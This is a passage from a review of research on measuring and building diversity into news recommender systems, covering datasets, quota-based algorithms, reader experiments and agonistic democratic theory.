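A better argument against a single score is that the goals conflict. If someone watches mostly rural drama, a list of rural dramas helps her recognise herself but doesn't broaden her horizons, so no one score can rate the list correctly for both purposes. A standard for topic variety might be feasible, since everyone mentioned topic, but it would leave out viewpoints and the people who appear in the content.

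Local definitions make it hard to compare systems. If a broadcaster reports 0.7 on its own measure and a library reports 0.4 on another, the numbers don't show which list is more diverse. Researchers rarely make such comparisons at present. According to *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey of papers that try to reproduce earlier results, most report ranking accuracy and pay relatively little attention to diversity. One remedy is to compute many measures for the same lists, as the software described in *Informfully Recommenders* (2025) does with intra-list distance, other traditional measures and the five RADio metrics. Each organisation could then name the measure it is aiming for and still publish the rest, provided it has the labels needed to compute them.

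Accountability is harder, since an organisation can still choose a standard it already meets, as with the RADio metrics. The Flemish public broadcaster VRT has a partial solution, which Iordache, Martin and Johnson (2025) studied through documents and interviews in *Public service algorithms*. VRT's 2021–2025 contract with the Flemish government requires a recommender that broadens users' tastes. VRT designed the measure itself, a "taste score" based on how evenly a person's viewing is spread over six categories, most of them genres. Someone who watches only fiction gets 0, and someone who divides their viewing equally among all six gets 100. The media regulator reviews the results.

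The regulator reported that between September and December 2022, the score doubled among users who had started with a low one. However, editors' manual choices contributed to the rise, and people selected for an unusually low score tend to score higher later even if nothing changes. The regulator would have needed a comparison group to separate the algorithm's effect from these. The score also doesn't measure viewpoints, so a viewer could reach 100 with six genres that all share one political outlook. Still, a government set the goal and an outside body checked the result, which is much more scrutiny than most recommenders face.

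The BBC has no such obligation. Its chief product officer told Iordache and colleagues that the algorithm should first learn what people like, to drive growth, and broaden its recommendations once the BBC has "earned our place". VRT faces the same commercial pressure. One of its market researchers said the duty to broaden tastes makes it much harder to build an algorithm that performs well.

### Values as rules and exceptions

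More recent interviews suggest that editorial values often enter a news recommender as a collection of rules without an overall definition. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 engineers, data scientists and product owners at nine organisations in Europe and North America, including the BBC, *Der Spiegel*, the *LA Times* and the aggregator Ground News. Nine of the 15 interviewees raised diversity as important. Some meant different stances on a topic or different sources. One worried that too many articles about war would tire readers and make them visit less, which is an argument for diversity as a way to retain readers.

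Twelve of the 15 mentioned business rules, which are fixed instructions that filter or reorder what the model recommends. One rule makes weather stories expire. Some rules follow from mistakes. At one organisation, a recommender linked an article about arson attacks at a New York synagogue to one about Holocaust Memorial Day, and the editors objected that the pairing might be inappropriate. Another organisation removes political titles from some lists to avoid promoting a political persuasion. This prevents one kind of bias but also stops the recommender from offering an opposing view. Different teams there had written similar rules in different ways, so even a single organisation may lack a common standard.

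Rules like these keep unsuitable items out but don't specify what mix should remain. The underlying model usually still optimises for behaviour. One product owner wanted recommendations to keep people on the platform over time, but said the team could only optimise and measure fairly short-term results such as clicks and plays. Two of the nine organisations did not personalise news at all, and one of these had dropped it after trying it for six months, partly because it went "against the ethos of our organization".

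Some teams do check their systems against their stated values. Three organisations had internal dashboards, and a product owner at one described using its dashboard to show colleagues that the recommender was not doing what they had asked. Kareem and colleagues interviewed only technical staff and product owners, so editors might describe the same systems differently.

### What public datasets leave out

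A news company can train a recommender on its own readers' clicks. Academic researchers rarely have access to such data, so they develop algorithms on public datasets, and newsrooms later adopt some of those algorithms. The Danish tabloid *Ekstra Bladet*, for example, trained its recommenders on its own data but took the algorithms from published research. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) argue in *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems* that gaps in the public data therefore limit what newsrooms can eventually use. They found 171 technical papers from 2022 to 2024 that built and tested a news recommender, and 98 of them (57%) used MIND, the Microsoft dataset that the RADio team used.

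MIND has no labels for opinion, style or format, so a system trained on its topic categories can learn that someone likes politics, but not which party's politics. The dataset includes only the articles' titles, abstracts, topic categories and links. By May 2025 the links no longer worked, so researchers starting now can't fetch the full text and label it themselves. About 30% of the articles are news and about 17% of those are labelled as politics, so political articles make up only roughly 5% of the total.

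Vrijenhoek (2023), in *Do you MIND?*, followed the categories through the recommendation process. News and finance, which she counts as hard news, made up 36% of all articles, 30% of the candidates that MSN selected for users, 27% of clicks, and about 25% of the top eight places in two recommenders trained on clicks. The analysis used one day of data and the larger test set covers six, so neither can show whether a recommender changes what people read over months. The MIND dataset also has no information about who the readers are, so it cannot show whether a system serves some groups worse than others.

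Three other public datasets fill some of these gaps. The most useful is EB-NeRD, which *Ekstra Bladet* published for a 2024 competition. It includes full text, sentiment scores and content types, though fewer than a quarter of its 125,000 articles are in the news category. Labelling those articles with a language model would remove one obstacle that van Drunen and Vrijenhoek emphasise, but it could not supply the text missing from MIND or years of reading histories. *Ekstra Bladet* also chose a six-week period without an election to avoid untypical behaviour, although a democratic theorist would most want to test a recommender during an election.

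Better data would not be enough without different incentives. The organisers of the 2024 competition encouraged entrants to consider aims beyond accuracy but chose the winner by how well each system predicted clicks, and all the entries maximised accuracy.

Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek want European law and policy to make better data available, though they find that no current EU law guarantees this. The Data Governance Act exempts public broadcasters from its rules on sharing data. The Digital Services Act lets researchers request data to study the effects of large platforms, but probably not to build alternatives. The EU also funds a shared "data space" for media companies. Pooling records from many websites would help less than it seems, because people's clicks depend heavily on each site's layout and algorithm.

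Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek base their legal argument on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression and under which states are the "ultimate guarantor" of media diversity. They infer that states should support public datasets, much as states have long funded public broadcasters, and that those broadcasters are well placed to publish the datasets. One dataset would not be enough, because parties and social groups differ between countries and change over time.

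Kareem and colleagues point out that public broadcasters typically have less user data than private companies. Checking whether a recommender serves minorities would require sensitive information about readers, a problem the Dutch library also raised. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek accept that privacy may sometimes outweigh the need for such data.

### Asking the public what matters

Even a dataset with full text and long histories would record what people read, not what they think is important for society. Some broadcasters collect these judgements. Swedish Radio has journalists label how their stories serve public service goals. The Dutch public broadcasting organisation NPO uses an app to poll thousands of people a day on the public value of what they have watched, and uses the answers as a weight in its recommender. But *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (Meese and Herbertson, 2025)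 points out that NPO hears only from people who chose to watch a programme.

Meese and Herbertson propose a nationally representative survey in Australia instead. They plan to collect every article News.com.au publishes in a month and automatically measure features of each headline, including how often people look up the names in it on Wikipedia, how emotional it is, how unusual its word combinations are, and how much it resembles clickbait. A clustering program then groups similar articles, and the researchers draw a sample from every group. Each respondent rates some of these articles for personal interest, public interest and more specific kinds of public value. A model then learns how the ratings relate to the features and predicts scores for unrated articles. A recommender can use these scores for re-ranking.

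The prediction step looks like the weakest part. The features mostly describe how famous the people in a headline are and how the headline is written, and neither has much to do with civic importance. Plain headlines about a change to water regulation and a garden show would both score low on fame, emotion and surprise. If respondents rate the two very differently, the model will have little basis for distinguishing them. Meese and Herbertson had not yet run the survey when they published the plan, so it was still unknown whether the features predict the ratings.

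They also want to build separate scores for groups with different civic priorities, because a single national average could hide minority views. They leave open what a recommender should do when a respondent rates a story as important to society but doesn't want to read it. Public value scores apply to individual articles, so a recommender that used them would still need a separate measure of the whole list's diversity.

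## Diverse news rankings built and tested with readers

A newsroom that has chosen a standard of diversity needs software that can meet it and readers who will open the articles. Most recommender systems add diversity at the end, by re-ranking a short list from a model trained on clicks, so they cannot recommend articles that model left out. In *D-RDW*, Li, Heitz and colleagues (2025) present an algorithm that applies an editor's chosen mix earlier, while many more articles are still available. They describe it as the first implementation of Helberger's deliberative model.

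### A random walk with an editor's quotas

D-RDW (Diversity-Driven Random Walks) starts from a network that links each reader to the articles she has clicked. A walk goes from a reader to an article she clicked, then to someone who clicked the same article, and then to an article that person clicked. Suppose Anna has clicked articles A and B, Ben has clicked A and C, and there are no other readers. Half of all walks from Anna go to A. Half of those continue to Ben instead of back to Anna, and half of those end at C, so C scores 1/8. An article scores higher when many people whose click histories overlap with the reader's have clicked it. New articles have no clicks, so the program links each one to everyone who read the three articles with the most similar text.

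Earlier recommenders of this kind ignored what the articles were about. D-RDW adds a target distribution, an editor's chosen share of the list for each kind of article. Li and colleagues tested it on EB-NeRD, the *Ekstra Bladet* dataset, with lists of 20 articles and one set of targets for the Danish political parties an article mentions.

| Parties mentioned | Share of dataset | Target share | Places in a list of 20 |
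|---|---|---|---|
| Government and its supporters | 2.66% | 15% | 3 |
| Opposition | 0.88% | 15% | 3 |
| Both | 0.41% | 15% | 3 |
| Independent or foreign parties | 16.96% | 15% | 3 |
| None | 79.09% | 40% | 8 |

A second set of targets covers sentiment, with 20% of the list clearly negative, 30% mildly negative, 30% mildly positive and 20% clearly positive. Only 2.5% of the articles in the dataset were clearly positive.

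To fill the list, the program solves a small optimisation problem. Let xᵢ be 1 if article i is on the list and 0 if it isn't, and let cᵢ be its score from the walk:

maximise Σᵢ cᵢ · xᵢ, subject to Σᵢ xᵢ = 20 and to the quota for every category

An editor who cares more about fresh news can replace cᵢ with a recency score. When no list of 20 meets all the quotas, the program can lengthen the walk by two steps to reach more articles. If that fails too, it finds the longest list that keeps the proportions and fills the remaining places at random.

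Editors can read these quotas and argue about them, which is much harder with the weights of a neural network. A publisher could also let readers adjust them as a setting. But the quotas are coarse. Three articles about one opposition party fill the opposition's places, even if there are many other opposition parties. Like RADio's representation metric, the quotas also use mentions of a party as a proxy for viewpoints.

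The table compares D-RDW with some of the other systems tested. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the places in the list are divided among the party categories, and the editor's target has a Gini of 0.250. AUC is the probability that a model scores a clicked article above an unclicked one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| System | Party Gini | Representation | Fragmentation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
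| D-RDW | 0.250 | 0.556 | 0.394 | 0.554 |
| Neural network (LSTUR) | 0.874 | 0.372 | 0.610 | 0.564 |
| LSTUR, re-ranked to the same quotas | 0.250 | 0.546 | 0.612 | – |
| Plain random walk | 0.856 | 0.376 | 0.582 | 0.565 |
| Random list | 0.873 | 0.366 | 0.705 | 0.500 |

D-RDW matched the party target, as expected, because it enforces quotas. The neural network also matched it once a re-ranking step applied the same quotas, so the random walk isn't necessary for party balance. But D-RDW had a lower fragmentation score than either the plain walk or the quotas alone, which means that its readers saw more of the same stories. This may be because only a few articles about Danish parties lie within three steps of most readers, so the quotas repeatedly pick the same ones.

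The representation scores are less useful. Li and colleagues treated a larger distance from the pool as better, because the pool is so unbalanced. But a different re-ranker slightly missed the party target and still scored higher on representation (0.575) than D-RDW. Measuring distance from the editor's target would have avoided this problem.

All the models predicted clicks poorly, and D-RDW did about as well as the rest. But the AUC measures a model's predictions before the quotas reshape the list, so the test doesn't show how much the quotas would reduce clicks. D-RDW clearly used less energy. Preparing its network took an estimated 2.8 watt-seconds, compared with 327 to 523 for training the neural models, and producing recommendations took 12, compared with 51 to 70. A newsroom could therefore update its lists more often, which matters because news goes out of date quickly.

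### Frames instead of topics

Quotas can apply to any label, including the way an article presents its subject. A frame is the angle a journalist takes: one immigration story may be about wages, another about border security and a third about fairness. Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025), in *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, used a language model to assign each article one of 15 frames. Their recommender scores an article as

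relevance to the reader + λ · similarity to the frames in her history

A negative λ favours frames the reader has seen less. On Brazilian news, lowering λ from 0 to −1 raised the distance between the frames in the list and those in the reader's history from 0.69 to 0.78, but AUC fell sharply, from 0.78 to 0.67. On *Ekstra Bladet* articles, the distance rose only from 0.63 to 0.65, and AUC fell from 0.61 to 0.56. The Danish readers had already seen an average of 11.8 of the 15 frames, compared with 3.8 for the Brazilians, so there were few new frames to show them.

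Frames could in principle let a recommender show readers different angles on the same subject, but the lists also shifted to other subjects because frames and topics are correlated and the formula did not hold the topic constant. The frame labels are also doubtful, since the classifier was right on 53% of a set of 300 Portuguese articles and was especially weak on abstract frames such as morality. It labelled a third of the Danish tabloid's articles as mainly about morality and only 0.27% as political.

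*Democratizing News Recommenders* (Hardy, Padó and colleagues, 2025) uses frames even earlier, when the system first retrieves candidate articles. The model predicts the topic, sentiment, political leaning and frame of the next article a reader is likely to open, then reverses some of these features at random before it searches. Like the other two teams, Hardy and colleagues tested their method on old data, so they could not measure how readers would respond to the new lists.

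### Viewpoints and thumbnails on Blendle

In *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces*, Mulder, Inel and colleagues (2021) tested a related method with readers of Blendle, a Dutch news aggregator. Three framing experts told them that an opinion piece usually states its problem at the start, discusses causes and passes judgement in the middle, and proposes remedies at the end. The software therefore compares two articles by the topics of their openings, the subjects and sentiment of their middles, and the suggestions near their ends.

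Re-ranking 214 articles about four topics for the greatest difference raised a diversity score from 0.55 to 0.79 and cut relevance from 0.58 to 0.27. The diversity score was based on the articles' topics, so the increase is weak evidence that the lists contained more viewpoints. For most of the topics, the re-ranked lists drew on fewer publishers, which made them less diverse when measured by number of sources.

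The online test included 2,076 users who often clicked on recommendations. For two weeks, Blendle showed them three recommendations below selected articles. One group got the most relevant articles and the other got the most different. The click-through rate per recommended article was 11% for the relevant lists and 8.7% for the diverse ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Mulder and colleagues conclude that people are willing to read diverse recommendations.

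This conclusion is reasonable, but the test does not rule out a loss from diversity. The observed rate was about a fifth lower, and the standard errors imply a rough 95% interval from a loss of 5 percentage points to a gain of 0.4. A loss of 5 points would matter a great deal to a publisher. The test was also narrower than planned because 18 of the 24 articles that carried recommendations were about the coronavirus.

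Presentation had a clearer relationship with clicks. People more often opened recommended articles that had a thumbnail image or more hearts, which count the users who marked an article as a favourite. Mulder and colleagues did not assign images or hearts at random, so the articles that had them may have been more appealing anyway. Hearts are especially hard to interpret because articles collect them by being read. Still, adding an image is easy to try, and a newsroom that ranks an unfamiliar viewpoint highly but shows only the headline may gain little from the high ranking.

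### What readers prefer, see and click

Even a well-presented list can matter less than its designers expect, because people also reach articles in other ways. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) audited six months of logs from a mobile news app, covering 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks. The audit treated users' stated interests, the articles recommended to them and the articles they opened separately.

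Users' stated interests predicted the category they clicked most fairly well, but predicted the other categories they read poorly. A user's most-clicked category was among their stated interests in 77% of cases, compared with 62% when Park shuffled the profiles among users. The overlap between stated interests and a user's top three categories averaged only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The recommendation lists accounted for few clicks. On days when a user had a list, 11.3% of clicks were on an article in it. Lists of the same length drawn at random from that day's recommended articles would have included the clicked article 9.1% of the time. The logs don't record whether a list was on the screen before the click, so some of the 11.3% may be coincidence. Headline sections accounted for 65% of all clicks. In an app like this one, even perfect quotas on the personalised list could leave about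 nine in ten clicks unaffected.

Park also shows that readers narrow the range of news they are offered, but by much less than a platform might infer from its raw logs. The largest category made up 37% of recommended items but 69% of clicks, which makes readers' interests look very narrow. But someone who gets 60 recommendations and clicks on three articles can cover at most three categories. Park therefore compared each user's clicks with a random sample of the same number of her recommendations. Entropy measures how evenly items are spread over categories. Before this correction, the average gap in entropy between recommendations and clicks was 0.29. Afterwards, it was 0.03 among users with at least five clicks and close to zero among those with at least ten. Clicks were still more concentrated than recommendations by 0.08 on a second measure, the sum of the squared category shares.

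A click records that someone opened an article. The logs contain no reading times, and the categories don't indicate viewpoint, so the audit can't show whether anyone paid attention to an opposing argument.

### Variety for one reader and for everyone

Recommendations can also make each person's choices more varied while making the audience's combined choices less varied. Researchers call this the diversity paradox. For example, ten listeners might each play a different local band until a recommender leads them all to play the same two hits as well. Each listener then hears three acts instead of one, but the two hits make up two-thirds of all plays.

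In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated this over two years with Amazon shopping data, Last.fm listening data and eight recommendation algorithms. Each simulated person follows a recommendation with a fixed probability and otherwise chooses independently. The algorithms retrain every month on the resulting choices.

People who relied more on recommendations generally spread their own choices more evenly, slightly for shopping and strongly for music. But total purchases on Amazon became more concentrated. With one algorithm, the Gini coefficient across all products rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everyone always did. On Last.fm the collective change was small, so whether more varied individual choices come with more concentrated consumption overall depends on the market and the algorithm.

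Barlacchi and colleagues argue that the gain for individuals is an illusion, because each person's diversity fell month after month at every level of reliance on recommendations. But it fell even at zero reliance, so following recommendations can't be the whole cause. The simulated people draw 40% of their independent options from items they have often chosen before, which would probably narrow their choices even without a recommender.

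The simulation does not include news, and convergence has a different meaning there. Obscure musicians lose when everyone plays the same hits, but participatory and deliberative democrats welcome shared news and would object only if everyone also read the same opinion of it. D-RDW's low fragmentation is therefore an advantage by its own deliberative standard.

Real news readers may not converge much. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) describes a field test in which personalised recommendations spread both the articles shown and the clicks slightly more evenly across a news site's sections. The effect on clicks was tiny, less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

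### Tolerance, knowledge and votes

The main democratic argument for diverse news is that it changes readers, for example by making them more tolerant or better informed. Heitz, Lischka and colleagues (2022), in *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy*, tested this over five weeks with an app that showed articles from six Swiss news outlets without naming the outlet. The final sample had three groups: 88 people saw the newest articles first, 35 saw articles that matched their politics, and 28 saw articles from across the political spectrum, with slightly more from the centre.

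The app placed each article on the political spectrum according to who read it. Users first answered more than 20 policy questions, which gave them a position on a left–right scale and a liberal–conservative scale. An article's position was the average position of the people who had read it for more than ten seconds. A like tripled a reader's weight in that average, a bookmark doubled it, and a dislike on political grounds removed it. At least five people in the chronological group had to read an article before the app could recommend it to the others. This method avoids the errors of text classifiers, but it measures the political position of an article's audience, which may differ from that of the article itself. In a manual check of 100 articles, most fitted their label.

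The treatment changed what people read. The average distance between a reader's position and that of her articles was 0.21 in the matched group, 0.35 in the chronological group and 0.43 in the diverse group, so the diverse feed was only modestly more challenging than one with no personalisation. Readers did not notice the difference, and gave similar answers across the three groups when asked how broad and impartial the news was. The groups were also similar in how much they used the app, how useful they found it, and the political knowledge and participation they reported.

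The diverse group did score higher on tolerance, measured by agreement with one statement about being able to relate to opposing political opinions. The effect depended heavily on politics. On a scale from 0 (most conservative) to 1 (most liberal), the fitted model gives

effect of the diverse feed, compared with the chronological one = 1.44 − 2.57 × political position

on a five-point answer scale. This is a gain of 1.44 points for the most conservative reader, nothing at a position of 0.56, and a loss of 1.13 for the most liberal. Heitz and colleagues describe the gain as smaller for liberals, but their own coefficients imply that the most liberal readers became less tolerant. With only 28 people in the diverse group, the estimates at either end are very uncertain.

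The researchers also measured tolerance only at the end, and they analysed only the 151 of 265 recruits who had used the app heavily. If they split the recruits as planned, about half of the diverse group remained, compared with two-thirds of the matched group. Readers who disliked opposing views may have stopped using the diverse feed, which would make the rest look tolerant. The null results are also uncertain. With groups of 28 and 88, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.6 standard deviations, while changes to whole feeds usually move broad attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations.

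The second study took place during the 2022 state election in Lower Saxony, Germany. Universität Hamburg's *When AI Selects Political News* describes a four-week trial of a similar app with six newspapers and three planned feeds: one that showed parties in proportion to their poll support, one that showed them equally often, and one that favoured the large parties. Lischka, Heitz and colleagues' poster *When Recommender Systems Select Political News* (2023) reports results for two groups: 65 people who saw the news as published and 78 who saw a feed that gave priority to small parties.

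The second group saw more about small parties and read more about the Greens, the liberals and minor parties. The groups differed in their knowledge of liberal and far-right candidates, and the accompanying paper, *Deliberative Diversity for News Recommendations* (2023), associates exposure to small parties with greater knowledge. The groups had similar party preferences but differed in voting for the Social Democrats. In a regression, people's party preferences explained that difference, and the feed showed no effect. The paper also reports that reading intensively about a party can change the direction of readers' attitudes towards its issues. This is weaker evidence about the algorithm, because readers chose how much to read.

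The result on knowledge is plausible, since people are unlikely to learn about candidates they never see. A deliberative democrat would also want this kind of benefit, because voters learned more about their options without changing sides. However, the researchers recruited extra supporters of small parties, who may have been unusually ready to read about those parties.

A larger experiment, *It Ain't Easy*, tested two of the qualities that RADio measures. Its 715 participants saw news with low or high levels of activating language and with few, some or many alternative voices. Diversity had at most very small effects on support for a policy, tolerance or political participation, and extreme diversification may have made readers less satisfied. Conference notes on snurb.info describe what appears to be the same experiment, in which Dutch participants read about a proposed transgender law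 in a news app and then voted on it. If the groups were about equal in size, the comparison of activating language could detect a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations, so a large immediate effect is unlikely. But participants used the app only once, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of reading a different mix of news for years. Detecting a lasting change of 0.05 standard deviations would take more than 6,000 people in each group.

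## The proposal for agonistic news recommendation

The Swiss and German experiments tested whether readers became more tolerant or better informed, which are natural goals for deliberative democrats. In *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory*, Sax (2022) argues that research on news recommenders relies too heavily on liberal and deliberative theories and should also take agonism seriously. An agonistic recommender would succeed if readers kept disagreeing fiercely without coming to see one another as enemies.

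### Mouffe's argument against consensus

In *The Democratic Paradox*, Mouffe (2000) starts from the fact that liberal democracy joins a liberal tradition of the rule of law, human rights and individual liberty with a democratic tradition of equality and rule by the people. The two can conflict, because a majority can vote to restrict someone's rights, and protected rights limit what a majority can do. Suppose a city's voters want to freeze rents and landlords reply that this violates their property rights. Mouffe argues that there is no neutral way to decide how far those rights extend. Any settlement favours one reading of liberty and equality, and it lasts only while its supporters have the power to maintain it. She calls this dominance hegemony. She worries most about settlements that people have come to see as the way things are, because opponents then have no legitimate way to resist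 them.

Mouffe uses this argument against deliberative democracy in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000), where she mainly criticizes the philosophers John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas. Rawls hoped that people with irreconcilable religious and moral views could still share a conception of justice. Habermas relied on procedure. He argued that if everyone affected can take part as an equal, raise any question and speak without coercion, participants can claim that the outcome serves everybody's interests. Mouffe objects that a discussion ends only when someone makes a decision, and that every decision excludes other options. If people describe the result as a rational consensus, they hide the exclusion and make it harder to challenge.

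She also predicts that when the main parties converge, people lose interest in politics, and their passions then gather around religious, ethnic or moral identities that democratic institutions cannot manage. She supports this empirical claim by pointing to the advance of right-wing populist parties in Europe, without systematically comparing countries.

If conflict is permanent, the task is to turn enemies, whom we try to destroy, into adversaries, whose ideas we fight but "whose right to defend those ideas we do not put into question". Adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what the two require. They can compromise, though Mouffe calls such compromises "temporary respites in an ongoing confrontation". She thinks emotion belongs in this struggle because people become loyal to democracy much more by identifying with a side in it than by hearing proofs that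 its institutions are rational.

She thinks a democracy cannot accept every confrontation, but she insists that whoever sets the limits should admit that those limits are political, and should not present them as demands of morality or reason.

### Whether the contrast with deliberation is fair

Several theorists think Mouffe criticizes a caricature of Habermas. Lincoln Dahlberg, whom Sax quotes, complains of "poor stylizations" of Habermas and believes a more generous reading leaves room for contestation and emotional ways of speaking. But he concedes that the narrow reading has some basis, since Habermas himself disliked such ways of speaking in politics.

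Mouffe's summary of Habermas is more careful than this charge suggests. She reports that he expects practical obstacles to ideal discussion, and that he does not look for rational agreement on questions about the good life or in bargaining over money. She objects to the ideal itself, arguing that the particular ways of life that seem to obstruct pure reasoning are what allow people to understand one another. They do disagree, but over less of everyday politics than her rhetoric implies.

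Knops (2012) argues that Mouffe contradicts herself, because her claim that universal rational consensus is impossible is itself universal, and she defends it with rational arguments. The adversaries in her theory also have to agree on some principles before they can oppose each other as adversaries. Eva Erman similarly argues that two sides need some shared understanding before they can recognise that they are in conflict.

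Mouffe has answers to parts of this. People can offer reasons without believing that reasons will eventually persuade everyone, and she quotes a remark by Ludwig Wittgenstein to that effect. She also accepts that adversaries need common ground, which she calls a "conflictual consensus" because they interpret it differently. But she cannot tell an authoritarian that denying opponents the right to speak is irrational. On her account, democrats have to defeat this position without a neutral argument against it.

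Other theorists want to keep agonism without this difficulty. In *Integrating Agonism with Deliberation*, Knops proposes treating agonism as the stage of deliberation at which differences become apparent. In *Agonism, Democracy, and the Moral Equality of Voice*, White (2021) distinguishes "tempered" from "imperializing" agonism. He classes Mouffe's agonism as imperializing, and he finds that kind fundamentally flawed.

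The dispute over who is right about Habermas matters less for recommender design. RADio's deliberative model sets a low target for activation, so it rewards calm language. This is very close to the picture of deliberation that Dahlberg objects to, so Mouffe's criticism applies to the metrics even if it is unfair to Habermas. A deliberative democrat who accepted Dahlberg's reading could raise the activation target without becoming an agonist.

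### From political theory to algorithms

In *Can an Algorithm be Agonistic?*, Crawford (2016) applied Mouffe's ideas to the software that ranks and recommends things online. She worries that a ranking displays the winner of a contest but hides the contest itself. For example, a shopper who looked up the technology critic Evgeny Morozov on Amazon saw recommendations for books by Eric Schmidt and Kevin Kelly, both of whom Morozov had publicly criticised. Amazon presented the books as items that the same customers had bought. This list might score well on a measure of viewpoint diversity, but the shopper could not tell from it that the writers were opponents.

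In another of her cases, Reddit users searched photographs for suspects after the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013. Hundreds of them upvoted a theory that one of the bombers was a missing student, and news organisations named him within an hour. He had nothing to do with the attack. Many users had disputed the theory in the same discussion, but anyone who looked only at the votes would have thought that users agreed with it.

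Crawford suggests borrowing from Wikipedia, where anyone can read earlier versions of an article and the editors' arguments about them. If YouTube or Facebook removed a video, it could leave a public page showing why people had found it offensive. She prefers this to demanding that companies publish their algorithms, because she expects them to refuse and thinks few people would understand a full description. X has since published its ranking code, so companies don't always refuse, but the code doesn't show why staff chose one weight over another.

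Her suggestion suits removals better than rankings, because a removal is a single event that people can argue about. A personalised feed differs for every user and changes with every visit, so a public debate would have to be about the rules and weights.

Crawford argues that many algorithms look like the opposite of agonistic when considered alone, but that people constantly struggle over them. Engineers disagree about designs and users try to game the results. In 2009, members of the forum 4chan rigged *Time* magazine's poll of influential people so that their site's founder won and the initials of the top 21 spelled a message. Calling this agonism stretches the term a good deal. The two sides were competing, but neither had to accept the other's legitimacy, which is what separates adversaries from enemies in Mouffe's account.

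The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt argues instead that people can design algorithms in agonistic ways, even if it is unclear whether a machine's decision can itself be agonistic. Her proposal for "agonistic machine learning" rests on the observation that there are always several ways to represent the same person in data, some of which differ radically. Somebody also has to choose a learning system's task, its measure of success and the examples it learns from. Hildebrandt wants organisations that base decisions on such systems to explore alternative choices and to let the people affected challenge them.

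In a news app, the task might be to order articles, the measure might be clicks, and the examples might be last month's reading. A rival version could learn from the interests people say they have. Park's audit found that these stated interests overlap little with what people click, so the two versions would produce quite different profiles of many readers. An operator who followed Hildebrandt would build both and publicly defend the one it prefers.

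Hildebrandt finds some support in EU data protection law, which requires organisations to state why they process personal data and, for certain automated decisions, to give people meaningful information about the logic involved. The second requirement covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and the order of a news feed probably does not qualify. Hildebrandt's aim also differs from Mouffe's. She expects open challenge to make systems more robust and fairer, much as testing improves a scientific theory, whereas Mouffe would expect people to keep disagreeing about what is fair even after all the testing was done.

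### Passionate content without enmity

Crawford and Hildebrandt do not specify what an agonistic list of news should contain. Sax begins to do so, but cautions that Mouffe has not written about news recommenders and that the argument is his own. He starts with two ideas from Helberger's critical model, to include more emotional or provocative content and to include more marginalised voices. He supports both only if the recommendations do not lead readers to see their opponents as enemies. This rules out maximising provocative content, whether across all topics or on one sensitive topic such as immigration.

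Sax uses the pandemic to show which content he would include and exclude. An agonistic recommender would include the views of people who wanted to eliminate the virus, people who wanted to reopen the economy and accept more deaths, vaccine sceptics, and medical experts. It would not always put the most objective or practical contributions first, and it would accept angry attacks on the establishment. But he would exclude conspiratorial content that portrays those in power as criminals who want to harm the population, because it denies that they are legitimate participants in politics.

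Sax draws this line according to how a text treats opponents, not whether it is true. A vaccine sceptic's article can be badly wrong about side effects and still qualify. A platform's misinformation policy, by contrast, would remove a polite falsehood and perhaps keep an insult. Publishers that already have such a policy would need to decide which rule takes priority.

The line is also hard to apply without checking facts. An article reporting that a minister gave pandemic contracts to friends accuses someone in power of a crime, and the accusation may be true. A filter that removed every text calling officials criminals would remove investigative journalism along with conspiracy theories. Another article might accuse a party of planning to abolish elections. If the accusation is true, the party has stopped treating others as adversaries, and the article is defending democracy. If it is false,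 the article may be turning a legitimate opponent into an enemy. The wording could be identical in both cases, so a program that used only the text could not tell which case it was. Sax acknowledges that the line is sometimes difficult to draw, and mentions far-right politics as another hard case.

### Estimating how much provocation a reader can take

The same article may stimulate one reader and enrage another, so Sax suggests that an agonistic recommender could be tailored to each reader. He builds on a proposal by Reuver and colleagues, who would estimate how much disagreement a reader accepts on an issue so that a diverse feed does not scare her away. An agonistic recommender would instead estimate how much provocation she can take before she is likely to start seeing other people as illegitimate. In 2022 he thought that nobody could do this reliably but that it might become feasible.

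Language models have since made it much easier to rate how provocative an article is, but the reader's reaction is still harder to measure. The recommender has to keep provocation below the most that a reader can take. Clicks do not reveal this limit, because someone who has come to hate the other side may click more than before. The operator would have to ask her repeatedly what she thinks of her opponents, or infer it from her comments, and link the answers to a record of what she had read. It would also need examples of people who had crossed the limit to work out where it lies.

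Errors would be common and harmful. If the estimates are too high as often as they are too low, and the feed takes everyone to their estimated limit, about half of the readers will get more than they can take. The operator could leave a safety margin, but that would remove some of the provocation that agonists want.

Later in the same article, Sax warns that the search for better diversity metrics gives companies a constant reason to collect more data about readers, including their political leanings and psychological characteristics. He worries less about readers' privacy than about the data making their behaviour easier to manipulate. The profile he suggests carries the same risk. A model that finds the point at which a reader begins to hate her opponents could help a company keep her below that point or push her past it, and she would have no way of knowing which it was doing.

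The suggestion also fits poorly with Mouffe's theory. She describes enmity as a relation between groups, which political institutions can change by giving collective passions an outlet. A personal limit treats it as an individual sensitivity instead. The readers closest to enmity would also get the mildest criticism of their own side, and so the least practice in hearing it.

### Who controls the recommender

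Sax regards better content metrics as "partial, imperfect solutions". The second part of his argument concerns the power of the people who run the recommender. He draws on Balázs Bodó's interviews at a dozen European quality news organisations, where editors, technologists and business managers had different views of what a recommender should do. If journalists stay out of the design, perhaps because the organisation doesn't want knowledge of the algorithm to influence their reporting, technologists and managers gain more say over which news people see. Sax does not recommend a particular division of labour, but he complains that outsiders can rarely find out what the division is, so they do not know what to object to or whom to address.

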